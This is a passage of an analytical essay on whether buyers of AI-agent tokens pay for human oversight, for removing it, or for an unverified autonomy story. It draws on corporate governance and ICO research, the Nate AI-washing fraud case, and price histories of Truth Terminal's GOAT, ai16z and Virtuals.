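Fama and Jensen accept that one or two people can efficiently do everything in a small firm, because they have most of the relevant knowledge. Such firms protect investors by limiting ownership mainly to the decision-makers and to relatives and business associates who know them well enough to discipline them. Fama and Jensen expect problems when control is concentrated but ownership is open to the public, as it is for an agent that acts alone and sells tokens to strangers. They predict that when outside venture capital enters a small firm, the investors will introduce some way of separating approval from management.

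Under this theory, a person can approve smaller trades in advance by setting a spending limit instead of reviewing every trade. The theory also doesn't require the approver to be human. A second AI system could do the job, although two copies of the same model might well accept the same forged invoice. Fama and Jensen expect outside directors to take care because a failure would damage their reputations, but a second copy of the model has no reputation to protect.

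The argument is about which organizations last, but a token founder who sells in the first week can profit from a badly designed venture before competition eliminates it. The need for separation probably also varies with what the agent does. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), a retrospective on Jensen's work, emphasizes that different forms of organization suit different activities because they handle conflicts of interest differently. An agent that posts jokes and holds little money can operate without an approver more safely than one that runs a fund.

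### What shareholders have paid for

Foreign companies that list their shares in the United States offer a test of whether investors pay for supervision, because a listing on a major US exchange brings US disclosure rules with it. *Why are foreign firms listed in the US worth more?* (Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz, 2004) compared such companies with others from the same country using Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. At the end of 1997, companies with any kind of US listing had ratios 16.5% higher than companies without one. For those on major exchanges the gap was 37%, even after controlling for differences between firms and countries. At that gap, if the market valued a company without a US listing at $100 million, it would value one with the same assets on a major US exchange at about $137 million.

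That large premium fits the theory, since companies on the major exchanges accept the strictest rules. But the market may have valued these companies highly before they listed. Other researchers have found that the premium disappears once they account for each company's earlier valuation. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that investors value well-supervised companies highly, but weaker evidence that supervision is the reason.

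Stricter rules do not always add value either. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act imposed new financial controls on companies listed in the United States, including many foreign ones. *Long-Term Effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on Cross-Listing Premia* finds that the foreign companies' valuation premium then fell by around 10%, although Doidge and colleagues had reached a different conclusion. It also describes an earlier comparison by Litvak, in which the losses fell mainly on smaller, more profitable and better-governed companies. Investors in a company that already has good controls may gain little from additional ones but still have to pay for them.

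A second line of research looks at shareholders' power to replace managers, which is closer to the question of who can stop an agent. *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2003) scored about 1,500 large US companies on 24 rules. A company got a point for each rule that weakened shareholders, such as one that staggers directors' terms so that nobody can replace the whole board at once. From September 1990 to December 1999, an investor who bought the companies with the strongest shareholder rights (5 points or fewer) and bet against those with the weakest (14 or more) would have earned 8.5% a year beyond what the strategy's risk would explain.

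Companies with strong shareholder rights also had higher profits and faster sales growth, and they made fewer acquisitions. Gompers and colleagues do not make a strong claim about cause, because nobody assigned the rules at random. Other company characteristics could account for up to a third of the difference in performance.

The 8.5% extra return suggests that investors in 1990 were paying too little for shareholder rights. If they had fully valued those rights, shares in the better-governed companies would already have cost more, and buying them would have earned only a normal return over the following decade.

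Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang (2010) tested this explanation in *Learning and the Disappearing Association between Governance and Returns*. They reproduced the extra returns for the 1990s but found that the same strategy's extra returns for 2000–2008 were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Companies with weak shareholder rights still had lower market values relative to their assets, and worse operating results. This is what should happen if investors had learned to price the difference.

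Other evidence in the study supports the same conclusion. Bebchuk and colleagues measured attention to corporate governance through newspaper articles, proposals by institutional investors and academic papers. When attention was in its lowest fifth, the strategy earned about 0.70% a month, and the return fell by about 0.23 percentage points with each step up to the next fifth. The profits of well-governed companies also tended to surprise the market more favourably than those of badly governed ones until 2001, but not from 2002 to 2008. By then, attention had risen sharply, perhaps because of the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

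The data behind both studies have serious problems. *Cleaning Corporate Governance* used thousands of company charters to check the index that Gompers and colleagues built, and found an error rate above 80%. Correcting the errors substantially weakened the link between shareholder rights and returns. According to a summary of the project in ProMarket (2021), the errors grew worse in the 2000s, when the extra returns vanished. Noisy data can hide a real pattern, so the errors might explain some of the disappearance. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because the link with company value persisted in the same data.

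If learning is the right explanation, investors needed about a decade to price rules in public documents, even though they had professional analysts and sceptics could bet against badly governed companies. Buyers of agent tokens often cannot find out who holds the keys, and sceptics cannot bet against a token on a bonding curve. If there is no discount for unsupervised agents today, that would therefore not prove that supervision is worthless, because buyers may not have learned its value yet.

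### What worked in earlier token sales

Initial coin offerings, in which new ventures sold tokens directly to the public, are a closer precedent than company shares. In *Initial Coin Offerings*, Howell, Niessner and Yermack (2020) studied more than 1,500 offerings that together raised $12.9 billion. They counted a venture as successful if it took on more employees and avoided failure. Success was associated with disclosure, signals of quality and a credible commitment to the project. One way for founders to commit is to lock up their own tokens so that they cannot sell early, which is bonding in Jensen and Meckling's terms.

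Survival and hiring are better measures of a real business than a brief jump in the token's price. But they do not directly show what buyers were willing to pay, and good founders may simply be more open. Another paper titled *Initial Coin Offerings* links better management to larger sums raised and higher returns, and finds that "highly visionary" projects did worse. Among the 21% of tokens that dropped off a major exchange, visionary projects were more likely to fail, and investors anticipated this.

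These results count against the idea that crypto buyers reward any exciting story. An agent pitched as running a business without people sounds a lot like the highly visionary projects that buyers in the earlier market seem to have discounted. However, neither result isolates the effect of a human check. A founder can publish a detailed plan and have an excellent record, yet still leave nobody able to stop the agent.

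### Who does the watching

The obvious weakness of this view is that small investors have little reason to pay for oversight themselves. In the earlier example, a $30,000 monitor prevents a $200,000 loss. An investor who owns 0.1% of the venture would gain only $200 from the monitor, and so would prefer that someone else pay for it. Only an investor who owns more than 15% would gain enough to hire the monitor alone.

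The problem is worse for low-value ventures, because monitoring costs do not fall in proportion to a token's value. The median token that Shen and colleagues counted was worth about $234,000. If a $30,000 monitor saved a fifth of that value, a single holder would need 64% of the supply to justify paying for it.

Marks (1999) notes in *The Separation of Ownership and Control* that economists generally attribute shareholders' lack of control to this difficulty of acting together. Grossman and Hart showed in 1980 that the same difficulty can block takeovers, one of the main threats to bad managers. A bidder who could improve a company has to buy out its small shareholders, but each would rather keep their shares and benefit from the improvement. If they all hold out for the improved price, the bidder makes no profit and gives up. With agent tokens, even this imperfect threat is often missing,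 since buying every token may not give control of the agent.

Anonymity makes it even harder for holders to act together, since any of them might be the founder using a second wallet. They would normally have to identify themselves to sue. Selling is much easier, but it leaves the treasury with the agent.

The founder can avoid part of the free-rider problem by arranging the monitoring before the sale. The cost then comes out of the founder's proceeds, so no holder has to volunteer to pay it. Jensen and Meckling's argument works this way, so the free-rider objection only partly applies to it. Buyers still need some way to confirm that the monitor exists, is independent and keeps working after they have paid.

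Defenders of the view answer that one party can watch on everyone's behalf. Diamond's 1984 theory of delegated monitoring explains banks in this way. If m lenders each spend K on checking a borrower, the total cost is mK. If they appoint one monitor, they pay K once, plus D, the cost of making sure that the monitor does its job. Delegation is cheaper when

K + D < mK

Delegating oversight adds a cost, D, because somebody has to make sure the monitor does its job. In Diamond's theory, a bank promises its depositors fixed payments, so its owners suffer if they check borrowers carelessly. The bank also lends to many unrelated borrowers, which makes it unlikely to fail through bad luck alone. A delegated monitor is therefore most credible when it would lose money by monitoring badly.

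Launch platforms do not meet that standard. Tokens graduate from a bonding curve automatically, so nobody vets the agent at that point, and the platform earns trading fees whether or not the agent is safe. A large exchange that chooses which tokens to list has more reason to vet the agent, because it has a reputation to protect. But its main sanction is to stop trading in the token, which hurts the holders and leaves the agent running.

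A large holder has enough at stake to investigate but may not use the findings to help anyone else. Someone with 20% of the supply who discovers that the agent is vulnerable can quietly sell to people who do not know. Such a holder is a useful monitor only if they cannot sell for some time and have the power to make changes, for example because large payments need their signature.

Lenders are a more likely source of demand for oversight. A lender gains nothing extra when a venture does spectacularly well and can lose the loan if it collapses, so it has little reason to favor an agent for being exciting. Jensen and Meckling point out that lenders often restrict what a borrower may do, and that borrowers have reason to suggest the restrictions themselves. An agent venture that borrows against its treasury might have to accept a spending limit or a kill switch, but a venture funded only by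 token sales has no lender to require either.

Fama and Jensen describe a form of control that small holders can use without cooperating. Investors in a mutual fund can discipline its managers by returning their shares for their portion of the assets, which leaves the managers with less money. An agent-run fund could give token holders the same right, which they could use anonymously. This would work best for a treasury of assets that are easy to price and sell. It would not help if the agent could lose everything in a single transaction, before anyone could withdraw.

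Delegated monitoring can therefore work for tokens when an identifiable party has money locked in and can restrain the agent or cut off its funds, but a typical bonding-curve launch has no such party.

### What the view predicts

If investors pay for oversight, tokens of unsupervised agents should sell at a discount to those of similar agents with checks. In the earlier example, the founder's inequality puts this discount at $200,000 if buyers bear and foresee every loss and pay no premium for autonomy. The discount should be larger when the agent controls more money or the founder has a smaller stake, and close to zero when the agent's treasury is empty.

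The timing of the discount would show how well buyers understand the risk. If they understand it from the start, the discount should appear as soon as they learn that nobody can stop the agent. If they understand it only later, unsupervised agents' tokens should start at ordinary prices and then perform badly, as the shares of poorly governed companies did in the 1990s. The second pattern would show that oversight is valuable, but founders who sold early would still have profited from leaving it out.

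If investors pay for oversight, founders should also advertise their controls and their identities. Using a real name gives investors some security, because disappointed buyers can sue the founder and future investors can avoid them. The record so far is mixed at best. Delysium and Agentium advertise the lack of human control. Fireblocks and Circle do promote spending limits, but they sell to customers who use agents with their own money and would bear the losses.

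The best test would be for a founder to give an independent group a switch that can only freeze payments, so that buyers would have little reason to object for fear of theft. The token's price should rise if buyers mainly want protection from losses, and fall if they are paying for an agent that nobody can stop.

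## The view that buyers pay for a story they do not verify

Both views so far assume that buyers know at least roughly who controls an agent. If buyers cannot see the real human checks, or do not look for them, prices could respond to the claim of autonomy alone.

### How true and false claims get the same price

George Akerlof explained the underlying problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using second-hand cars. The seller knows whether a car is sound, but the buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars sell for the same price, which reflects their average quality. Economists call this pooling. Owners of good cars then keep them because the price is too low. This lowers the average quality and therefore the price, and in the extreme case nobody sells a car.

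Suppose buyers would pay $150,000 for a venture whose agent runs alone and $100,000 for the same venture with a person in charge. If they think 60% of the founders who claim autonomy are telling the truth, they will pay $130,000 for any venture that makes the claim. A founder who secretly keeps a person in charge gains $30,000 by lying, while an honest founder gets $20,000 less than buyers would pay if they could check.

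Pooling also changes which choice earns the founder the most. In the earlier example, removing the check raised bids by $50,000 but cost $200,000 in underlying value. A founder who only pretends to remove it gets the higher bids and keeps the $200,000. Pretending is therefore better unless the founder expects exposure to cost more than pretending gains. A founder who plans to sell everything quickly has less reason to keep the check, because later losses will fall on someone else.

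The buyers in Akerlof's model know that some sellers lie, and they bid less as lying becomes more common. If only 10% of the founders in the example were honest, the price would drop to $105,000. A large premium that survives widespread faking therefore needs another explanation. Buyers may believe nearly everyone, enjoy the story whether or not it is true, or expect to resell to someone who does. Exposing the fakes would change the minds of buyers who had believed them, but not necessarily the minds of other buyers.

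If buyers pay for oversight, a founder can also falsely claim to have a human reviewer, which is as easy as hiding one.

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) shows how better sellers can avoid being pooled with worse ones. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but they can infer it from a degree if less able people find studying so hard that the higher wage isn't worth the effort. A signal works when the reward justifies the effort or expense for honest people but not for imitators. Writing "fully autonomous" in an agent's profile takes no effort or expense whether or not it is true, so the label cannot separate agents that are fully autonomous from those that are not.

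### Promises and code in the token sales of 2017

The closest test of whether token buyers pay for real controls predates AI agents. In *Coin-Operated Capitalism* (2019), Cohney, Hoffman and colleagues examined the 50 initial coin offerings that raised the most money in 2017, about $2.6 billion in total. They compared what the founders promised in marketing and sale documents with what the software did. They could read the code of 45 projects, and looked for three protections against insiders: a cap on the number of tokens, a commitment to destroy some of them, and vesting, which releases the founders' tokens gradually so they cannot sell them all at once.

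| Protection | Projects that promised it | Promise found in the code | Promise not found in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on supply | 40 | 29 | 11 |
| Destroying tokens | 19 | 12 | 7 |
| Vesting | 36 | 11 | 25 |

In 12 projects, insiders could also change the token's code after the sale, and only four of the 12 had told buyers so. Polybius, which planned an online bank, had disclosed that it would amend its code to let holders vote, but the code allowed much wider changes, which took effect after three days for every holder who did not opt out. This resembles an agent-run venture with a hidden human, since buyers thought fixed rules governed their tokens while someone could still rewrite them.

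Missing code does not prove that a founder broke a promise. Founders can keep their tokens because of a contract or to protect their reputation, and Cohney and colleagues accept that they may have overlooked some protections.

Buyers do not seem to have minded when a project's code did not match its promises. Of the 49 projects the researchers could score, 35 had at least one mismatch, yet every project in the sample had raised more than $20 million. The researchers then followed token prices to the end of 2018, using data from Robert Bartlett, a law professor. Tokens whose founders had promised vesting earned higher returns than the rest, but those with vesting in the code did no better than those with only the promise. Promises to cap supply showed the same pattern. Buyers also had little help in checking the code. Only one of the five most popular English-language sites that rated token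 sales published anything about code quality.

The evidence on prices is much weaker than the evidence that projects' code did not match their promises. As with shareholder rights, ordinary returns after the sale could mean that buyers had already paid for coded vesting in the sale price. Cohney and colleagues had no natural experiment to settle this. Only 11 projects had coded their vesting, so price swings, which mostly followed Bitcoin's, could easily have hidden a moderate effect. The sample also contains only the year's biggest successes, so it would miss any projects that buyers refused to fund because of their code.

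However, Cohney and colleagues cite research by Rhue that found lower market capitalizations for tokens with known bugs listed on Etherscan, a public website for browsing the Ethereum blockchain. Some buyers may therefore respond to faults in the code once someone else has found and published them.

### Labels that moved share prices

Companies sometimes change their name and little else, which lets researchers measure what the name alone is worth. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied companies that adopted internet-style ".com" names and found that their shares returned about 74 percentage points more than expected over the ten days around the announcement.

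The gain was similar whether or not the company did much business online. It did not fade afterwards, though that may reflect the length of the internet boom more than the companies themselves. Investors could easily find out what these companies did, so they were ignoring the facts. Rau has since written that investors in hot markets buy firms with "even a vague connection to the hot industry".

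The same thing happened with blockchain, but the gains were shorter-lived. *Riding the blockchain mania* (Cheng, De Franco, Jiang and Lin, 2019) examined the first official filing in which each of 82 US-registered companies mentioned the technology, and separated companies with vague plans from those with a real commitment or track record. Shares in the companies with vague plans rose during a seven-day window around the filing and lost most of the gain within 30 days, while shares in the others barely moved. Companies with vague plans made most of the disclosures during the boom, and investors reacted more strongly when Bitcoin was rising, according to the researchers' own summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Riding the Mania of Blockchain* (2019).

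Share prices may already have reflected the serious companies' projects, so the weak reaction to those companies does not show that investors preferred empty plans. But *I am a blockchain too*, which covers 713 announcements worldwide, also finds larger gains for speculative ones. Shares in that sample rose by an average of about 5% on the day of the announcement.

Other research found that investors responded more strongly to companies with more developed projects or capabilities. *Blockchain Speculation or Value Creation?* (Autore, Clarke and Jiang, 2020) found that share prices rose by an average of nearly 13% when companies first revealed blockchain investments, then fell over the next three months. Companies whose investments were at an advanced stage, or later appeared in their financial statements, had larger initial gains and lost little or nothing afterwards. *Market reaction to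 blockchain news* (2026), which covers 593 announcements in China, also reports stronger reactions for companies that already had real digital capabilities.

These results suggest that some investors can tell substance from a label and that the market corrects many of its mistakes within weeks or months. That is fast enough to protect patient shareholders but too slow to stop an insider from profiting by selling in the first week. Token buyers have less information, since few agent-run ventures publish anything like a company's financial statements.

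AI labels have produced similar jumps. *A rose ai by any other name* (Brown, 2026) describes Algorhythm, a company that sold karaoke products before announcing an AI project to cut the distance trucks drive empty. Its share price tripled, then fell back to its karaoke-era level. In April 2026 the shoe brand Allbirds said it would sell its shoe business, rename itself NewBird AI and provide computing power for AI. Its shares rose from just over $2 to more than $24, but were below $10 by the end of the month.

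These two cases cannot show what an AI label is worth on average, because they drew attention for their unusually large share price moves. Allbirds was also planning to enter a new business, so its shareholders were reacting to more than a name. In all of these examples the label was a fashionable technology, but a founder who advertises an autonomous agent also claims that no person is involved.

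### The hidden workers at Nate

Albert Saniger founded the shopping app Nate in 2018 and told investors that its AI could complete a purchase on any retailer's website after a single tap. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, brought a civil case. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, so the details that follow are the authorities' allegations.

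Nate told investors that its assistant could buy things online "without human intervention". According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), an employee of one venture capital fund asked in February 2020 how often a human had to get involved. Saniger answered that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the sites that mattered most. In reality, people were completing virtually every order by hand. Within weeks, that fund and another each invested $4 million.

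Nate raised about $34 million more in a round that closed in June 2021, when Saniger also sold $3 million of his own shares. That month an employee confirmed to Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Saniger used hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre to place the orders, told staff to keep the automation rate secret, and restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it. The SEC adds that engineers stood by during demonstrations and had a list of potential investors' email addresses, so that workers could complete those people's orders quickly.

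The fund whose employee asked about human involvement had also tested the app by buying something with it. The purchase went through, but that could not show whether a human was involved, because the goods arrive whether software or a hidden worker fills in the form. Buyers of agent tokens who judge an agent by its posts and payments likewise cannot tell whether a human is behind them.

If the allegations are true, Nate's founder had a strong incentive to hide people, and investors paid more than $42 million for a company that only appeared to be automated. But they were probably paying for the saving, c in the founder's inequality, rather than for the absence of people itself, the autonomy premium, a. Software can process a million orders for little more than it costs to process a thousand, while a call centre needs many more workers. The contractors were also doing the work rather than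 supervising a machine that could do it, so hiding them is not quite the same as hiding a human check. Nobody knows how much Nate would have raised if it had disclosed the contractors' role.

The investors were professionals who asked the right question and allegedly got a false answer. They cared whether the story was true but failed to verify it. An anonymous buyer who cannot question the founder or visit the office would find it even harder to discover a hidden worker.

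The truth affected Nate's funding once it came out. After a news article cast doubt on the company's use of AI in June 2022, it could not complete its next funding round. It closed in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly all the money they had put in.

*The First Real Test* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, groups the case with others about "AI washing", or making false or exaggerated claims about AI. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, settled such cases for $225,000 and $175,000 without admitting or denying the findings. Those penalties are small compared with the sums Nate raised, but Saniger faces possible imprisonment, and the SEC is also seeking civil penalties and a ban on his running public companies.

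MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that the court released Saniger on a $250,000 bond and allowed him to live in Spain. According to Quinn Emanuel, both cases were at an early stage as of June 2026. Pretrial motions in the criminal case were due in September, and a conference was set for 5 November. The criminal case is the first about AI claims to head towards a trial instead of a settlement, so it may clarify how far a company can exaggerate before it commits fraud.

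### Whether proof would separate the agents

One objection is that buyers can now check for a hidden human, which Nate's investors could not do, because sealed hardware of the kind TEE_HEE used can certify that no person holds an agent's keys. A founder whose hidden human needs those keys could not get the certificate without giving them up, so buyers could distinguish that founder's agent from one with no hidden human.

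This would work if Spence's condition held. Suppose again that buyers bid $50,000 more for a venture without a human check. A founder whose agent rarely makes mistakes might lose $10,000 of underlying value by giving up control, while one whose agent needs constant correction would lose $200,000. Only the first founder would want the certificate, so buyers could infer from it that the agent was reliable as well as independent.

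But this works only if founders bear the losses. Someone who plans to sell all their tokens within a week will hardly care about the $200,000 and can get a certificate for a terrible agent. Buyers would be wrong to take that certificate as a sign of quality, even though it is genuine.

Proof of who acted does not show that the agent is safe. A certificate remains accurate even if a stranger tricks the certified agent into sending away its whole treasury, and there may be nobody who can stop the payment. To judge safety, buyers would need to know how the agent behaves under attack, how much it can spend and who can pause it.

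Buyers would also have to look at the proof and understand it. Most of the token code from 2017 was public, and Cohney and colleagues found little sign that what the code did affected the price buyers paid. A certificate is easier to read than code, especially if an exchange or launch platform checks it and displays a badge. But some founders would certify only a minor part of their system and show a similar badge, and buyers who did not read the details would pay them just as much. Proof can therefore help mainly those people who already want to know who controls an agent.

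### What the view predicts

If buyers pay for a story, an agent's token price should follow the attention it gets, measured by followers, mentions and news coverage. Once researchers account for attention, who holds the agent's keys should have little effect on the price. Tokens of agents with proof of autonomy should also sell for no more than those of equally famous agents whose founders only claim it. The Chinese blockchain research gives a hint that prices follow attention, as *Market reaction to blockchain news* reports larger price moves after news on social media than after news in newspapers.

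The discovery of a hidden human should matter little unless it contradicts the story buyers paid for. It did at Nate, because the company's value depended on doing without people. It might do less harm to Truth Terminal, whose creator approved its posts, if its followers came mainly for the jokes. Blockchain data cannot show whether a person or an agent acted, so such discoveries usually depend on an insider, a reporter or a confession. They will therefore be rare, which will leave researchers few cases to study.

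The word "unless" could make this prediction impossible to refute. A defender of the view can say that the story lost its appeal if the price falls, and that it kept its appeal if the price doesn't. To avoid this, researchers could read each venture's marketing before looking at any prices and judge how much of the venture's appeal depends on having no human in charge. Exposure should then lower prices most for the ventures that depend on it most, and barely affect the others.

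The three views predict different price movements after the same event:

| Event | Investors reward removal | Investors pay for oversight | Buyers pay for a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| A founder gives up the keys and can prove it, but few people notice | Rises as buyers find the proof | Falls as buyers find the proof | Hardly moves |
| A founder announces full autonomy with great publicity and no proof | Rises only as far as buyers believe it | Falls only as far as buyers believe it | Rises |
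| A hidden human comes to light | Falls | Rises, unless buyers now distrust the founder | Hardly moves, unless the story breaks |

If a token's price rises after the agent's founder gives up control, buyers may be rewarding the removal of the human check, or the announcement may just have drawn more attention to the token. A comparison with an equally well-publicized announcement that leaves control unchanged, such as a new mascot, could help distinguish these explanations. If both announcements raise the price by the same amount, buyers are probably not paying for the removal of the check.

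## What agent token prices show

Agent tokens have traded heavily since October 2024, which provides some prices to compare with these predictions. The best-known case is Truth Terminal, whose creator said openly that he kept control of it.

### Truth Terminal and GOAT

Andy Ayrey, a web designer in New Zealand, released Truth Terminal in June 2024. He had trained a version of Meta's Llama model on conversations involving another chatbot, Claude Opus. The bot posted jokes and musings on X about an invented religion based on a crude internet meme.

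In July, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, noticed the bot. Squiffs reports in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* that it asked him for $10,000 to $15,000 to improve its model and $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security. He sent a one-time grant of $50,000 in bitcoin.

Andreessen's $50,000 in bitcoin may have gone to a person rather than an unsupervised agent, although Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, call the bot "autonomous". Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* argues that Andreessen knew he was giving the money to Ayrey, who could change the bot's code or shut it down at any moment. The Daily Dot could not tell whether the bot had any access to the wallet.

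On 10 October 2024 an anonymous person launched Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), a memecoin based on the bot's religion. CoinDesk's *Crypto Degens Baited an Experimental AI Bot Into Promoting a Memecoin* (2024) reports that the launch cost less than $2. Token holders kept tagging the bot in their posts, and it soon endorsed GOAT.

| October 2024 | GOAT's market capitalization | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | About $4,000 | Launch on pump.fun |
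| 11th | $1.8 million | The bot is about to endorse the token |
| 16th | $300 million | The endorsement has spread |
| 21st | About $220 million, at $0.21 a token | Followers suspect that a person writes the posts |
| Soon after | $413 million, at $0.39 | Ayrey has explained the mistake |
| By the 25th | Almost $900 million, at $0.85 | A new peak |

GOAT's opening value of $4,000 was roughly the dollar equivalent, at the time, of the 28 SOL at which its bonding curve started, so it did not reflect anyone's estimate of the token's worth. The bot's endorsement mattered far more, since the token's capitalization rose more than 160-fold in the following five days.

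Some buyers misunderstood what they were buying. DL News quotes Arthur Hayes, a founder of the crypto exchange BitMEX, who said he bought as soon as he heard about "an AI launching its own memecoin and religion", although the AI had not launched the coin.

### Who controlled the bot

Ayrey said in July that he approved the bot's posts before they appeared. CoinDesk repeated this on 16 October, when GOAT was worth $300 million. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* did too, when the token was worth $450 million, and added that the average person didn't really care.

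*The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024) describes lighter editing, in which Ayrey filtered out racist posts and chose which messages the bot answered. But the bot could act only through Ayrey, so strangers who tried to trick it into sending them money could not succeed.

Ayrey therefore held nearly every human check on Truth Terminal while GOAT rose, and this was public information. GOAT's price did not depend on him giving up control, but it may have depended on buyers believing that he had, because the coverage was inconsistent. Squiffs, for example, described the account as "controlled entirely by artificial intelligence".

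On 20 October the bot misspelled "groups", and followers decided that a person was writing its posts. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reports that GOAT then fell by nearly 60%, to $0.21. BeInCrypto's *GOAT Meme Coin Plummets 50% Amid Doubts Over AI-Driven 'Terminal of Truths'* reports a 50% fall in a day. Ayrey explained that language models also make spelling mistakes, especially after reading a lot of posts on X, and the price recovered more than half of the loss.

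The fall suggests that many buyers cared whether an AI had written the jokes. It is much weaker evidence about human checks, because the rumour was that a person wrote the posts, not that a person approved them. While reassuring buyers, Ayrey also said that he controlled the bot's wallet. The price recovered anyway, so buyers seem to have hardly cared about that control.

One episode in a very volatile token is weak evidence for that. Some sellers may have known that the bot was real and sold because they expected others to panic. The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* (2024) reports that GOAT fell by almost 17% in a day later that week, as interest in AI memecoins cooled.

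At the end of October someone took over Ayrey's own X account and used it to promote a different memecoin, and followers who bought it lost money. Buyers trusted Ayrey as well as his bot, so the thief did not need to trick the bot. A human check can therefore add a risk if one person performs it and an outsider can impersonate that person.

GOAT's rise also did little to fund the project. Ayrey and the bot together held about 0.3% of the supply, all of it received as gifts, according to Blockworks. At the peak price of $0.85, their tokens were worth about $2.7 million on paper, out of a market capitalization of almost $900 million. Ayrey continued to manage the bot's holdings. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* that Ayrey sold the bot's holdings of another memecoin privately, on condition that the tokens be "held responsibly".

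### ai16z and Virtuals

Ai16z went further than Truth Terminal by promising an agent that would manage other people's money. Shaw Walters founded it in October 2024 as an investment fund to be run by "AI Marc", an imitation of Andreessen. Token holders could suggest trades, and AI Marc would give more weight to people who held more tokens or whose earlier suggestions would have made money.

The token was worth nearly $100 million before the agent could trade alone. The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* reported that the project's FAQ then promised autonomous trading "in the near future". ai16z's *spaces notes* also list the goal that the agent act for itself, "not just have humans execute actions on his behalf". Walters later told ChainCatcher that AI Marc was running as an autonomous investment agent and making trades.

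The fund's software, Eliza, became popular with other developers, and ai16z renamed itself ElizaOS in January 2025. The total market value of its token peaked that month at about $2.7 billion.

In April 2026 the law firm Burwick Law filed a class action against Walters, his company Eliza Labs and others. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026) reports the central claim that the project was marketed as an autonomous fund while Walters and other insiders controlled it. In a community update from ElizaOS (2026), a core developer replied that the team had code to prove it had built everything it promised. Code cannot show who made the trades, so this reply does not answer the claim of insider control.

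The Block reports that Walters called the claim "ridiculous" but said the project could not afford to fight it. The team settled by handing over the remaining treasury and other available funds, and no court decided who was right. Walters said in August that the token was "dead".

Virtuals Protocol introduced bonding-curve launches for agent tokens in the same month ai16z began, and developers had launched more than 17,000 agents on it by September 2025. Its software splits an agent into a planner and several "workers" that carry out tasks, including transactions. Developers choose which abilities to add to an agent, including whether it can trade.

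### What the treasuries and holders gained

*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on agents that invest. Yu and Sui work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investor, and Zhao works at the blockchain company Ava Labs. They might be expected to favour the industry, which makes their bleak results more convincing but also warrants some caution about their conclusion that the losses reflect an immature market rather than a flaw in the platforms' model.

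The researchers started with about 1,900 crypto projects labeled as AI and narrowed these to 1,035 that invest, or advise on investing, through decentralized markets. From the publicly available services among them, they picked ten large ones with a range of strategies. The ten are not a representative sample.

Only three of the ten projects traded with pooled funds: ai16z, Axelrod and Alpha Arena. Two put money into passive strategies such as lending, and the other five gave advice or simulated trades. Four projects had public wallets, but Yu and colleagues could not tell for any of them whether software or a person had started the transactions. The settings of individual ElizaOS agents are also private, even though the underlying software is open.

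The four projects that had raised funds anonymously through public tokens all disclosed at least some of their trading, while the four that worked through customers' own wallets disclosed very little. Outsiders could therefore see more of what the token-funded agents did, but they still could not see who was doing it.

To analyze profits, Yu and colleagues studied a partly different group, made up of 11 treasuries on Solana and the 925,323 wallets that had held the matching tokens. They left out agents on Virtuals because buyers there must first acquire VIRTUAL, which makes it hard to link a holding to a particular agent.

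They took each wallet's balance at the end of every day. If it had risen, they recorded a purchase at that day's median price, and if it had fallen, a sale. They assumed that each wallet sold its oldest tokens first, then calculated

total gain = realized gain + (tokens held × current price − cost of those tokens)

Suppose someone buys 100 tokens at $1 and another 100 at $3, then sells 150 at $2. The first 100 bring a gain of $100 and the next 50 a loss of $50, so the realized gain is $50. If the price then falls to $0.50, the remaining 50 tokens, which cost $150, are worth $25, and the person has lost $75 overall.

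By the end of February 2026, holders were down $191.7 million in total, while the treasuries were up $34.3 million. The tokens had fallen by an average of 93% from their peaks. SOL's largest fall during the study was 54%, so a general drop in crypto prices explains only part of their decline.

| Token | Wallets | Holders' total gain or loss | Median wallet | Wallets in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
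| ai16z | 323,320 | −$4.5 million | −$3.93 | 26% |
| Truth Terminal | 287,946 | +$24.1 million | −$0.01 | 36% |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | +$8.4 million | −$0.19 | 24% |
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | −$165.8 million | −$29.69 | 6% |
| Seven others | 81,642 | −$53.9 million | −$21.05 to $0 | 4% to 28% |

(Multiplying the average result by the number of wallets gives the totals for ai16z, Aiccelerate DAO and the seven others.)

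Aiccelerate DAO accounts for 87% of the $191.7 million net loss but only about 1% of the wallets. A single wallet lost $56.7 million on it, a third of that token's total. The wallet's owner may not have paid that much, because the method cannot distinguish a purchase from a gift. If a project gave its own team tokens at the peak, the later fall in their price would count as a loss to holders. The net loss is therefore an unreliable estimate of what the public lost.

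The net figure also doesn't show how much money moved between holders. The top 1% of profitable wallets (2,590 wallets) took 81.4% of all gains, or $1.81 billion. Gains must therefore have totalled about $2.2 billion, and losses about $2.4 billion. The abstract describes these wallets as the top 1% of wallets, but they were the top 1% of profitable wallets, or about 0.3% of all wallets. Most other wallets had little at stake, and the median result for eight of the 11 tokens was between zero and a loss of about $4.

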